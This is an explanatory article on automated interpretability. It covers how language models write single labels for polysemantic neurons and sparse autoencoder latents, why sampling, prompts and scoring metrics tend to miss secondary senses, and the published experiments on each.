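# Single labels for neurons and features that have several meanings

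## How a neuron gets a label, and what it means for it to have several senses

In automated interpretability, a language model describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A large network has too many parts for people to inspect one by one, so researchers give the language model some of the inputs that activate a part and ask for a short description. That description becomes the part's label, which other people use to search the network and reason about it. But many parts respond to several unrelated things, and a short label has room for about one of them.

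### Neurons and latents

Researchers labelled neurons before other parts of a neural network. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is its activation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces a new activation at every token.

In the simplest case, a neuron's activations are easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. Turning it up or down pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. "The word blue" would be a complete label for this neuron. It is monosemantic, which means it has one sense, or one coherent kind of input that makes it activate.

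Plenty of neurons are not like that. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, contains a neuron with the catalogue number 4e:55 that activates on cat faces, on the fronts of cars and on cat legs. One might suspect a hidden common element, headlights that look like eyes for instance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, checked this with feature visualisation, which means generating images that drive the neuron's activation up. They got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared feature behind them. (Whether cat faces and cat legs make one sense or two is a matter of judgement, and anyone who tries to count senses runs into the same question.)

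Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small model with a single layer. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text.

Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning back to Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2016 described "multifaceted" neurons that fire for many types of feature. The newer term also requires the features to be unrelated, which is what matters for labelling. A neuron that activated on shops seen from the street and on shops seen from inside would be multifaceted, but "shops" would still describe it.

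Because single neurons so often mix senses, much of the labelling work has moved to a different unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-expresses the activity of a layer. Write x for the list of all the layer's activations at one token. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each a fixed pattern across the neurons, and approximates x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

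where b is a constant and every fᵢ(x) is zero or positive. Each of these learned features is a latent, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for the total size of the latent activations, which leaves most latents at zero for any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents, and found the latents more monosemantic than the neurons. The word "unit" covers both, whichever of them somebody is labelling.

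### Polysemanticity and superposition

People often use these two terms interchangeably. One can observe polysemanticity in a single unit by collecting the inputs that activate it and finding that they involve unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the activation by hand alters behaviour connected with each concept.

The superposition hypothesis would explain why single neurons look polysemantic. Under this hypothesis, a layer with d neurons represents m features, with m much larger than d, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. Each feature can still have its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and this works because only a few features are present at once. Any single neuron takes part in many of these directions, so it responds to many features.

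Finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition, even though superposition implies them. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that neuron labels are not enough to determine the number of features in a layer or their geometry.

Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise must choose among three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model must always choose between two equally likely tokens, and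 the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated senses. The same team also trained real models in which only one neuron could activate at a time, which rules out superposition, and still did not get cleanly interpretable neurons.

A neuron can also come to respond to several features by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can link several features to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then preserve those links. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) lists the splitting of words into sub-word tokens as another possible cause, since one fragment can belong to quite different words.

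Mixed senses in latents have a separate cause. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives them from features that often occur together, when an autoencoder must reconstruct its input accurately using few latents. These features don't have to be correlated. For example, two independent features that each appear in nine out of ten inputs will appear together in about eight out of ten.

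Some neurons may also appear polysemantic only because of how an observer interprets them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to inputs that share a word form. A neuron that tracked the word "bank" would have activating examples about loans and about rivers, so a reader would count two senses even though the neuron responds only to the spelling. A unit may also track a single concept that the observer doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see a unit that tracked entropy rise with heat and also when two gases mix, and would probably label it polysemantic.

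A good single label exists only in these last two cases, where the difficulty is finding it. In the other cases, how the senses came to share a unit matters little to the labeller.

### The pipeline of 2023

The standard way of producing labels dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They worked at OpenAI, which had built both models. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, 307,200 in all. Both models are long out of date, but the procedure is not. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who rebuilt it in order to try out other prompts, describe it closely:

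1. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron they picked out the five excerpts with the highest single activations, its top examples.
2. GPT-4, in the role of explainer, received these five excerpts as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, along with a few worked examples of the task. It wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. This is the label.
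3. A simulator, again GPT-4, received the label and some excerpts that the explainer had not had. From the label alone it predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token.
4. The team computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means that the prediction is worthless.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a later audit of these labels, reports that scoring used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. The explainer was given only five excerpts out of 60,000, or one in 12,000, so it received no examples of a sense that never produced one of the neuron's five highest peaks.

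OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the label accounts for most of what the neuron does when it activates most strongly. These were well under 1% of the neurons, and OpenAI said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Lee and colleagues reran the original prompt on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as explainer and a cheaper model as simulator, and got an average score of 0.12.

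The developers knew that neurons with several senses were part of the problem. OpenAI wrote in its list of limitations that it had focused on short explanations, while neurons may behave in ways that are impossible to describe succinctly. As examples, it said that neurons "could be highly polysemantic (representing many distinct concepts)" or could represent a single concept that people have no word for. Jeff Wu, one of the project's two leaders, told a reporter that many neurons "activate on five or six different things" with no discernible pattern, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. The list of contributions in the paper by Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

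The labelling method has stayed much the same, but the units it labels have changed from neurons to sparse autoencoder latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to latents within months. It took the 20 text fragments with the highest activations, showed GPT-4 five of them to get a label, had GPT-3.5 simulate the activations from that label, and correlated the simulated activations with the real ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the method to how a person would label a unit, by looking at the snippets on which it activates. *Circuit Insights* (2025) finds that most work in automated interpretability still builds on the OpenAI pipeline, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls it the dominant framework.

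The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of examples. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) prints a full prompt, which instructs GPT-4o to infer "the common characteristic" of the strongly activating tokens and summarise it in a single sentence, without listing examples of words. These instructions are sensible for a unit with one sense, but a unit with three has no common characteristic, and a language model will nearly always write a sentence anyway.

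### One label for "A or B or C"

A simple model shows how a one-sentence label can go wrong. Suppose that a unit activates on every input that belongs to sense A, B, or C, and on no others. This is crude, because real activations vary in strength, and a secondary sense may activate the unit more weakly than the main sense, which is the one behind most of its activating examples. But with this model we can define a correct label exactly.

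Huang and colleagues treat a label as the set E of all strings that fit it, and call the label true of a unit if the unit activates on exactly those strings. For the unit just described, the correct set is S = A ∪ B ∪ C. A label can miss it in two directions:

recall = |E ∩ S| / |S|  and  precision = |E ∩ S| / |E|

A label's recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the label. Its precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit.

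The next example uses three of the language neuron's senses from earlier. Of every 100 activating excerpts, 60 contain academic citations, 25 contain HTTP requests and 15 are in Korean. These proportions and the labels that follow are invented.

The label "References in academic papers" names only the main sense. Its precision may be perfect, since every citation activates the unit, but its recall is 0.60 because it doesn't cover the other 40 excerpts. This is probably the most misleading of the failures, because the label looks like a good label for a monosemantic unit.

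"Text that is not ordinary English prose" is an umbrella label, vague enough to cover all the senses, so recall rises to 1. But the label also fits recipes, tables, poems, source code and everything in French. If a collection of texts contains 5,000 excerpts that fit the label and only 100 of them activate the unit, precision is 0.02. A record on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects units and their labels, shows how an explainer drifts toward labels this broad. The tokens that activate one latent most strongly come from names such as "John", web terms such as "HttpClient" and various programming libraries. In its working notes, the explainer describes them as the first parts of technical terms, code elements and names, which is true but would also fit an enormous number of other tokens.

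"Surnames in brackets, slashes, or the city of Seoul" is an incoherent disjunctive label because its items do not correspond to the neuron's senses. Each item is an incidental detail from some activating example. The label covers part of each sense, but it also matches dates written with slashes and English news reports from Korea. Other disjunctive labels, such as "Academic citations, HTTP requests or Korean text", are exactly right under the model, with recall and precision both equal to 1. A reader who has only the label cannot easily tell whether its items correspond to the senses.

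Comparing labels from different explainers does not settle which ones are sound. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page shows labels that newer explainers wrote with OpenAI's 2023 method, mostly for latents. GPT-4o labeled one latent in Google's Gemma 2B as names of places, while GPT-4o mini labeled it as discussions of economic agreements or negotiations. The latent may have two senses, or one of the explainers may be wrong. A reader who saw only one of the labels would not know to question it.

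Neuronpedia began later in 2023 as a game in which players wrote labels for neurons, using OpenAI's data, and voted on them. An early player remarked that many of the neurons clearly had more than one meaning and proposed a separator to keep the meanings apart within a label. The site's builder, Johnny Lin, replied that a plain "or" should be enough, since the score would reflect both parts of the label, and he considered encouraging players to write labels like "cat or tomato or purple". The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested a button for marking a neuron as a polysemantic mess. Lin later became less sure about "or", because a label with four or five meanings would be unwieldy and players could resubmit the same list in a different order. Separate labels would avoid these problems, but the game would then need a voting system that allowed several labels to win. He left the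 question open and added it to his to-do list.

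## Controlled tests of what gets left out when examples are chosen and summarised

A label can lose a sense at two points. If none of the excerpts that go to the explainer shows the sense, the explainer cannot name it. Or the explainer receives examples of the sense and leaves it out anyway. Write a for the probability that no example of a given sense reaches the explainer, and q for the probability that the explainer omits the sense after receiving at least one. The label then lacks the sense with probability

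a + (1 − a)·q

Better sampling lowers a, while a better prompt or explainer lowers q. Readers can't tell from the finished label which of the two went wrong, so distinguishing them requires an experiment or, for part of a, some arithmetic.

### Drawing examples at random

Suppose that a sense accounts for a share p of a unit's activating examples, and that a pipeline draws n of those examples at random. Each draw misses the sense with probability 1 − p. If the pool is much larger than n, then

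a = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the sense | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

A sense that makes up a tenth of the pool will be missing from ten random examples about a third of the time, and from twenty about an eighth of the time. Five examples, the number in OpenAI's 2023 pipeline, would be very few even if they were drawn at random. For the invented neuron from the previous section, with 60% citations, 25% HTTP requests and 15% Korean text, five random excerpts would include all three senses only 39% of the time.

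These figures are also slightly optimistic because they count a sense as present if it appears just once. An explainer given nineteen citations and one HTTP request could reasonably treat the request as noise. If a sense makes up a tenth of the pool, the chance of drawing at most one example of it is 39% with twenty draws and 8% with forty.

A few more draws fix the problem for a sense of that size, but a sense that makes up 1% of the pool needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

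### Taking only the strongest examples

The formula doesn't cover the usual practice of taking the top examples. That selection depends on how strongly a sense activates the unit, and the sense's share may hardly matter.

In an invented example, a unit has 10,000 activating excerpts. Nine in ten show a common meaning, with an average activation of 3, and the rest show a rare meaning, with an average activation of 5. Both sets of activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that any of the five strongest excerpts shows the common meaning is about 2%, so the explainer would almost always label only the rare meaning, with a recall of 0.10. Five excerpts drawn at random would miss the common meaning only once in 100,000 tries. Taking more top examples would help little, because the strongest forty would contain, on average, less than one excerpt with the common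 meaning.

Real units may not be this lopsided. If two senses reach similar peak activations, the top examples will include both in roughly their true proportions. But a pipeline that uses only the top examples can't distinguish these units from lopsided ones.

### The same neuron on four collections of text

The share p depends on the collection of text it is measured on, and a sense that is common in one collection may be missing from another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading a single collection can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018 whose final layer turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

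The top examples for neuron 221 would support a confident label in each of three sets of text, but the three labels would have nothing in common. In questions from the website Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they were sentences that began with a date, such as one about a German bomber in September 1940. In sentences from online novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

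The full study used those three collections and a random sample of Wikipedia, 624,712 sentences in all. The team picked 25 neurons at random and gave annotators sets of ten sentences, which were either a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not which kind of set it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets, so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. Across the four collections, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

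Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same test on 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a random mixture to represent anything, so the result for neurons should not be read as 2.5 senses per neuron. The team attributes much of the effect to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the outermost cluster changes from one collection to the next. Annotators added some error too, as the number of patterns they reported per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

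In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences most distant from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

Some of the neurons' behaviour did carry over between collections. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than expected by chance, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that top examples are a poor way to find such regularities, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top ten may share one that the neuron does not track.

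They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Merging the datasets into one would probably not be enough. When they compared two datasets for the same neuron, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of comparisons, all ten top sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A top ten from the merged pair would therefore have come entirely from one dataset and would not have shown the other's pattern.

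### Sampling across the whole range of activations

The alternative is to choose examples without favouring the strongest activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, researchers at EleutherAI and Northwestern University compared three ways of choosing examples for the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B: taking the strongest, drawing at random from all activating excerpts, and taking a fixed number from each band of activation strength. They tested these on more than 500 latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

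They then tested each label on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. In the detection test, a scorer that had the label judged whether each excerpt would activate the latent. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the tokens marked in an excerpt were the ones that activated the latent. The embedding test used a small model to measure how similar the label and the excerpt were. These are the median scores:

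| Examples for the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draw | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over activation bands | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| (A random label, for comparison) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from the strongest examples did somewhat worse on two of the tests and better on the third. They produced fewer false matches with non-activating excerpts but also matched fewer of the weakly activating ones, so precision was higher and recall lower. The team points out that a test on top examples alone would not have shown the drop in recall. The random draw and the spread draw gave nearly the same results, as one would expect, because each tenth of the ranking holds equally many excerpts and taking the same number from each reproduces the overall mix.

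The differences are small compared with the variation between latents. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83 for the top examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 for the spread of examples. The team also did not count how many senses each latent had, so the gain in recall may come from capturing secondary senses or from describing one sense more fully.

In one case it does look like a recovered sense. From the strongest examples of a latent in layer 8, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, in chemistry or computing for instance. From examples across the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Detection rose from 0.74 to 0.93. (This could be one more unit that tracks a spelling, in which case "words beginning with buff" would have been a better label than either.)

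A latent in layer 32 showed the opposite result. Its strongest examples produced a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on detection. Examples from the whole range were more varied and produced a label about tokens that come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label covers a large part of English and scored 0.54, barely better than a random label. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes this as a general problem with single descriptions of polysemantic neurons, which are prone to vague generalisations that predict activations poorly.

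The same researchers varied the number of examples. The median detection score was 0.71 with ten examples, 0.72 with twenty, 0.74 with forty and 0.73 with sixty. By the arithmetic above, going from ten random examples to forty should cut the risk of missing a sense found in a tenth of examples from 35% to 1.5%, yet the score rose by only 0.03. Perhaps few of these latents had a sense of that size. The explainer may also have left out the extra senses even when the examples included them, or the scores may not be sensitive to them.

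### Artificial neurons with known senses

Measuring how often an explainer leaves out a meaning it was shown requires knowing what the unit's meanings are. Nobody can be certain of these for a real unit, but researchers can build an artificial unit that responds to concept A or concept B by design. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this "or" a popular model of polysemanticity. It classes a label that captures only one of the concepts as too specific, the same error as labelling a neuron "black cat" when it activates on all cats.

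*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of over 2,000 functions with known behaviour, built to test methods of describing black boxes. It includes 200 functions that imitate neurons responding to words, 140 with a single concept and 60 with two. One of the 60 responds to anything connected with time and duration or with winter sports. The language model Vicuna-13B simulates the neuron. It is instructed to answer 1 if a word is related to either concept and 0 otherwise, and the activation is the probability it gives to answering 1. The team checked the single-concept functions against lists of words people associated with each concept. The average activation was 0.85 on words listed for a function's own concept and 0.08 on words from other lists.

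GPT-4, the explainer, was told that a function might respond to more than one concept and was asked for all of them. When it had to choose its own test words, it scored 0.56 on the 200 functions. When it received ten words with their activations, two related to the function and eight unrelated, it scored 0.89. Without supplied words, the models tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. Much of the difference in scores is therefore probably due to the failure to find the right examples.

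The score that matters for q is the one on the 60 two-concept functions, but the paper does not give this number. It plots GPT-4's scores by function type when GPT-4 chose its own words, and notes that complex functions are usually harder than simple ones.

Nor can one work back from the pooled score. To test a label, Schwettmann and colleagues had a second model pick which of three words the function responds to, so that guessing would give 0.33. Consider a label that names only one of two concepts. If half the test words come from each concept, the judge gets the first half right and has to guess at the rest, for an average of 0.67. Now suppose that GPT-4 left out a concept in every one of the 60 functions, and labelled the other 140 so well that the judge reached 0.98, its accuracy with correct descriptions. The pooled score would be

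0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.89

which is the published figure. GPT-4 could also have named both concepts every time and made its mistakes elsewhere. The result is compatible with any value of q between 0 and 1.

The ten-word lists may also leave out one of a function's concepts entirely. Only two words in each list relate to the function, and the paper does not specify whether a two-concept function always gets one word for each concept. If the two words were drawn at random from a pool with ten for each concept, both would belong to the same concept 47% of the time. GPT-4 would then have had no evidence of the other concept unless it tested words of its own.

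Much the same group later built artificial neurons for images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) used them to test MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4 with vision. MAIA looks at the images that activate a neuron most, forms hypotheses, and then generates or edits images to check them. About two dozen of the benchmark's 85 neurons respond to either of two concepts. A detector searches the image for each concept, and its confidence becomes the neuron's activation. If both concepts are present, the activation is the average of the two confidence scores.

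Some of the pairs, such as stairs and fruit or firework and whisker, are completely unrelated. For others, such as dog and horse or truck and train, an ordinary category word would nearly cover both, so these neurons do not test whether an explainer can report two unrelated senses.

MAIA's instructions explicitly require a description to list every concept the neuron responds to, joined by "OR". Human judges then saw the correct label beside two competing descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier captioning system, MILAN, in 73% of trials, and to those of human experts in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%. These percentages combine single-concept neurons, "or" neurons and neurons that respond to one concept only when another is present, and Shaham and colleagues give no breakdown. Even with a breakdown,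 q could not be calculated, because a description that names only one of two concepts still wins its trial whenever the competing description is worse.

The paper reports that when MAIA generated a picture that activated a neuron more strongly than the top images had, it sometimes stopped experimenting and wrote a label for that one picture. This would leave the neuron's other meanings out of the label. An instruction in the prompt may have contributed: "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." An agent that followed this literally would discard a secondary sense that activated the neuron reliably but less strongly, even after finding it.

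*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a more systematic agent, which proposes competing hypotheses about a unit and tests them with prompts written for the purpose. Its explanations are better than one-shot labels for units in Google's Gemma 2 models and for neurons in a kind of language model whose weights are mostly zero. Such an agent could lower both a and q, because it can look for missing examples and has a reason to keep considering a second hypothesis. The overall improvement doesn't show whether a, q or both fell.

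### What the prompt asks for

The prompts for both sets of artificial neurons asked the explainer to report every concept. Prompts for labelling real latents tend to ask for the opposite. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tells the explainer to describe the features "that are common in the examples", to keep the result "short and concise", and not to "make lists of possible interpretations". It also says the explainer need not mention uninformative examples, so the explainer can drop a lone example of a secondary sense.

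The prompt's ban on lists is presumably meant to prevent labels that offer several guesses about a single sense, which are not much use. But it also rules out labels that describe each of several senses. An explainer that followed the prompt would have to either name the main sense or find a broader description that covers them all. The label that mentioned both buffers and Buffy, strictly speaking, broke the ban.

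The paper that introduced that prompt also reports tests of other changes to the prompt and the explainer. Leaving out the activation values lowered median detection from 0.74 to 0.73. So did asking the explainer to reason step by step, although those steps again directed it towards "general shared features". Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 0.75, and using the smaller Llama 8B gave 0.70. Labels that people wrote for 100 of the latents scored 0.74. So a stronger explainer soon stops helping, at least with instructions and scores like these. All the tests kept the request for a common pattern and the ban on lists.

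No published study seems to have compared the two kinds of instruction on the same units. Comparing the results for the artificial neurons with those for the real latents does not isolate the effect of the instructions, because the units, explainers and scores also differ.

Nobody appears to have measured q, the rate at which an explainer that has received examples of two senses reports only one. A simple experiment could use two-concept functions like those in FIND, give the explainer twenty activating examples, and vary how many belong to the second concept from one to ten. It would count the labels that name both concepts, first when the prompt asks for the common pattern and then when it asks for every concept. The value of q matters more as sampling improves. With forty random examples, a sense with a one-tenth share fails to reach the explainer only 1.5% of the time, but if q were one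 half, the label would still omit that sense 51% of the time.

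## Whether scores notice a missing sense

Most pipelines give each label a numerical score, which people who use the labels rely on to detect omitted senses. If a label covers only a tenth of the inputs that activate a unit, its score can range from 0.10 to a perfect 1, depending on the formula and on which inputs the scorer tests.

### The same label under different measures

Suppose a unit activates on 1,000 of 1,000,000 contexts: 700 from sense A, 200 from sense B and 100 from sense C. For now, each context either activates the unit or doesn't. The label "A" fits 700 of the 1,000 activating contexts, so its recall is 0.70. It fits no inactive contexts, so its precision is 1.

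Two measures combine recall and precision into one number:

F1 = 2·|E ∩ S| / (|E| + |S|)

intersection over union = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|

For "A", F1 is 1,400/1,700, or about 0.82, and intersection over union (IoU) is 700/1,000, or 0.70. The two scores always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Correlation also works for activations that vary in strength. Write aᵢ for the unit's activation on context i, cᵢ for the activation that the label predicts there, and ā and c̄ for the averages. Then

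r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

If activations and predictions are both yes-or-no and rare, the correlation r is close to the square root of precision times recall, which is 0.84 for "A". Cosine similarity uses the same formula as r, but without subtracting the averages.

Other measures compare two groups of contexts. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the label predicts a higher activation for a context that activates the unit than for one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Inverse AUC swaps the roles of label and unit. It is the chance that the unit's activation is higher on a context that fits the label than on one that doesn't. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on contexts that fit the label minus its average on all the rest.

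The table compares "A" with three other labels for the same unit. "C" names only the rarest sense, "A, B or C" names all three senses, and an umbrella label fits all 1,000 contexts that activate the unit and 49,000 that don't.

| Measure | "A" | "C" | "A, B or C" | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Intersection over union | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 |
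| Correlation | 0.84 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9997 | 0.9991 | 1 | 0.02 |

Every measure gives the complete label a perfect score. Inverse AUC and the mean activation difference score "A" almost as high, and even "C", which leaves out nine tenths of what activates the unit. Both measures count contexts with an omitted sense among those that don't fit the label. For "A", these are 300 of 999,300 contexts, so they make almost no difference to the average.

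AUC is lower when a label omits a sense, but it is much higher for the umbrella label than for "A". This matters in practice because many pipelines use AUC or something equivalent. For a yes-or-no label, AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating examples and its accuracy on non-activating ones. Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and random inactive examples gives roughly the same number. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones per latent. Anyone who used such a test to choose between "A" and the umbrella label would choose the umbrella label.

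### Deleting half the positives, or doubling them

Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng at UC San Diego tested measures of this kind in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They rewrote 19 published ways of evaluating labels in a common notation, NeuronEval, in which every evaluation compares a list of activations with a list of which inputs contain the labelled concept. This gave them 18 measures to test.

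They take the correct concept for a unit, corrupt its labels, and check whether the score falls. In the missing labels test, they remove each of the concept's positive inputs with probability one half, which makes the concept too specific. In the extra labels test, they mark random inputs as positive until the number of positives roughly doubles, which makes the concept too generic. They rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1 and compute the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if this share is above 90% in every version of both tests.

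The team ran the tests on real units from eight settings in vision and language, and on simulated ideal units that activate exactly when the concept is present. The ideal units had five activation frequencies, from about half of all inputs down to one in 10,000. These are the results for 11 of the measures, rounded to whole percentages:

| Measure | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units |
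|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
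| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |

(AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all the thresholds at which one could call a prediction positive.)

Only the top five scores pass the missing labels test. Precision, inverse AUC and the mean activation difference fail it, so they don't reliably penalise a label that names only one of several senses. Precision fell for 46% of real units, about what chance would produce, because deleting positives at random leaves precision unchanged on average.

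Recall, AUC and correlation on a top-and-random sample failed the extra labels test, so they don't reliably penalise umbrella labels. The top-and-random correlation, which OpenAI's 2023 pipeline reported, also fell slightly short of 90% in the missing labels test on real units. Plain accuracy failed both tests. In the worked example, a label that fitted no context would be 99.9% accurate.

Most of the failures occur because the units activate rarely. At a simulated frequency of one in 1,000, the same as in the worked example, deleting half the positives lowers F1 by 0.33 but inverse AUC by only 0.0003. For a unit that activates on about half of all inputs, the same deletion lowers inverse AUC by 0.17, which is easy to notice. Sparse autoencoder latents are designed to activate rarely, so measures that only work on units that activate often are a poor fit for them.

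The counts depend on the cutoff. For the final layer of an image classifier, inverse AUC counted as falling for 4% of units with a cutoff of 0.01, 21% with 0.001 and 78% with 0.0001. Leaving out a sense therefore often lowers inverse AUC slightly, but a scorer that tests a few hundred inputs could not tell a drop of 0.0001 from sampling error. Even a smaller cutoff would miss omissions for sufficiently rare units, because the drop in inverse AUC shrinks towards zero as units get rarer, while the drop in F1 stays at about a third.

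Deleting random positives may not resemble losing a whole sense, so the team also tested units that stand for broad categories in an image classifier. They replaced the correct category with its largest subcategory instead of a random half of the category. F1 fell for 92% of units (97% with random deletion), and inverse AUC fell for 54% (52% with random deletion). The subcategories of one category are more closely related than the senses of a polysemantic unit, but this shouldn't matter much, because these measures depend only on which inputs overlap and how strongly they activate the unit, not on what the inputs mean.

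### Random text and rare triggers

Even with a good formula, a score can miss a meaning omitted from a label because of where the test inputs come from. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a latent that activates only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Both are rare, so the latent activates on only about 0.01% of tokens. Its label mentions Socrates but not Los Angeles.

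If a scorer tests this label on 1,000 random tokens, there is about a 90% chance that the latent never activates, because either name is unlikely to appear. The scorer then correctly predicts "does not activate" for every token, and the label gets perfect accuracy. A label about Aristotle, tax law or any other subject missing from the sample would get the same score. The opposite problem occurs when a latent activates on nearly every token, because random text then contains few or no inactive examples that could show the label is too broad.

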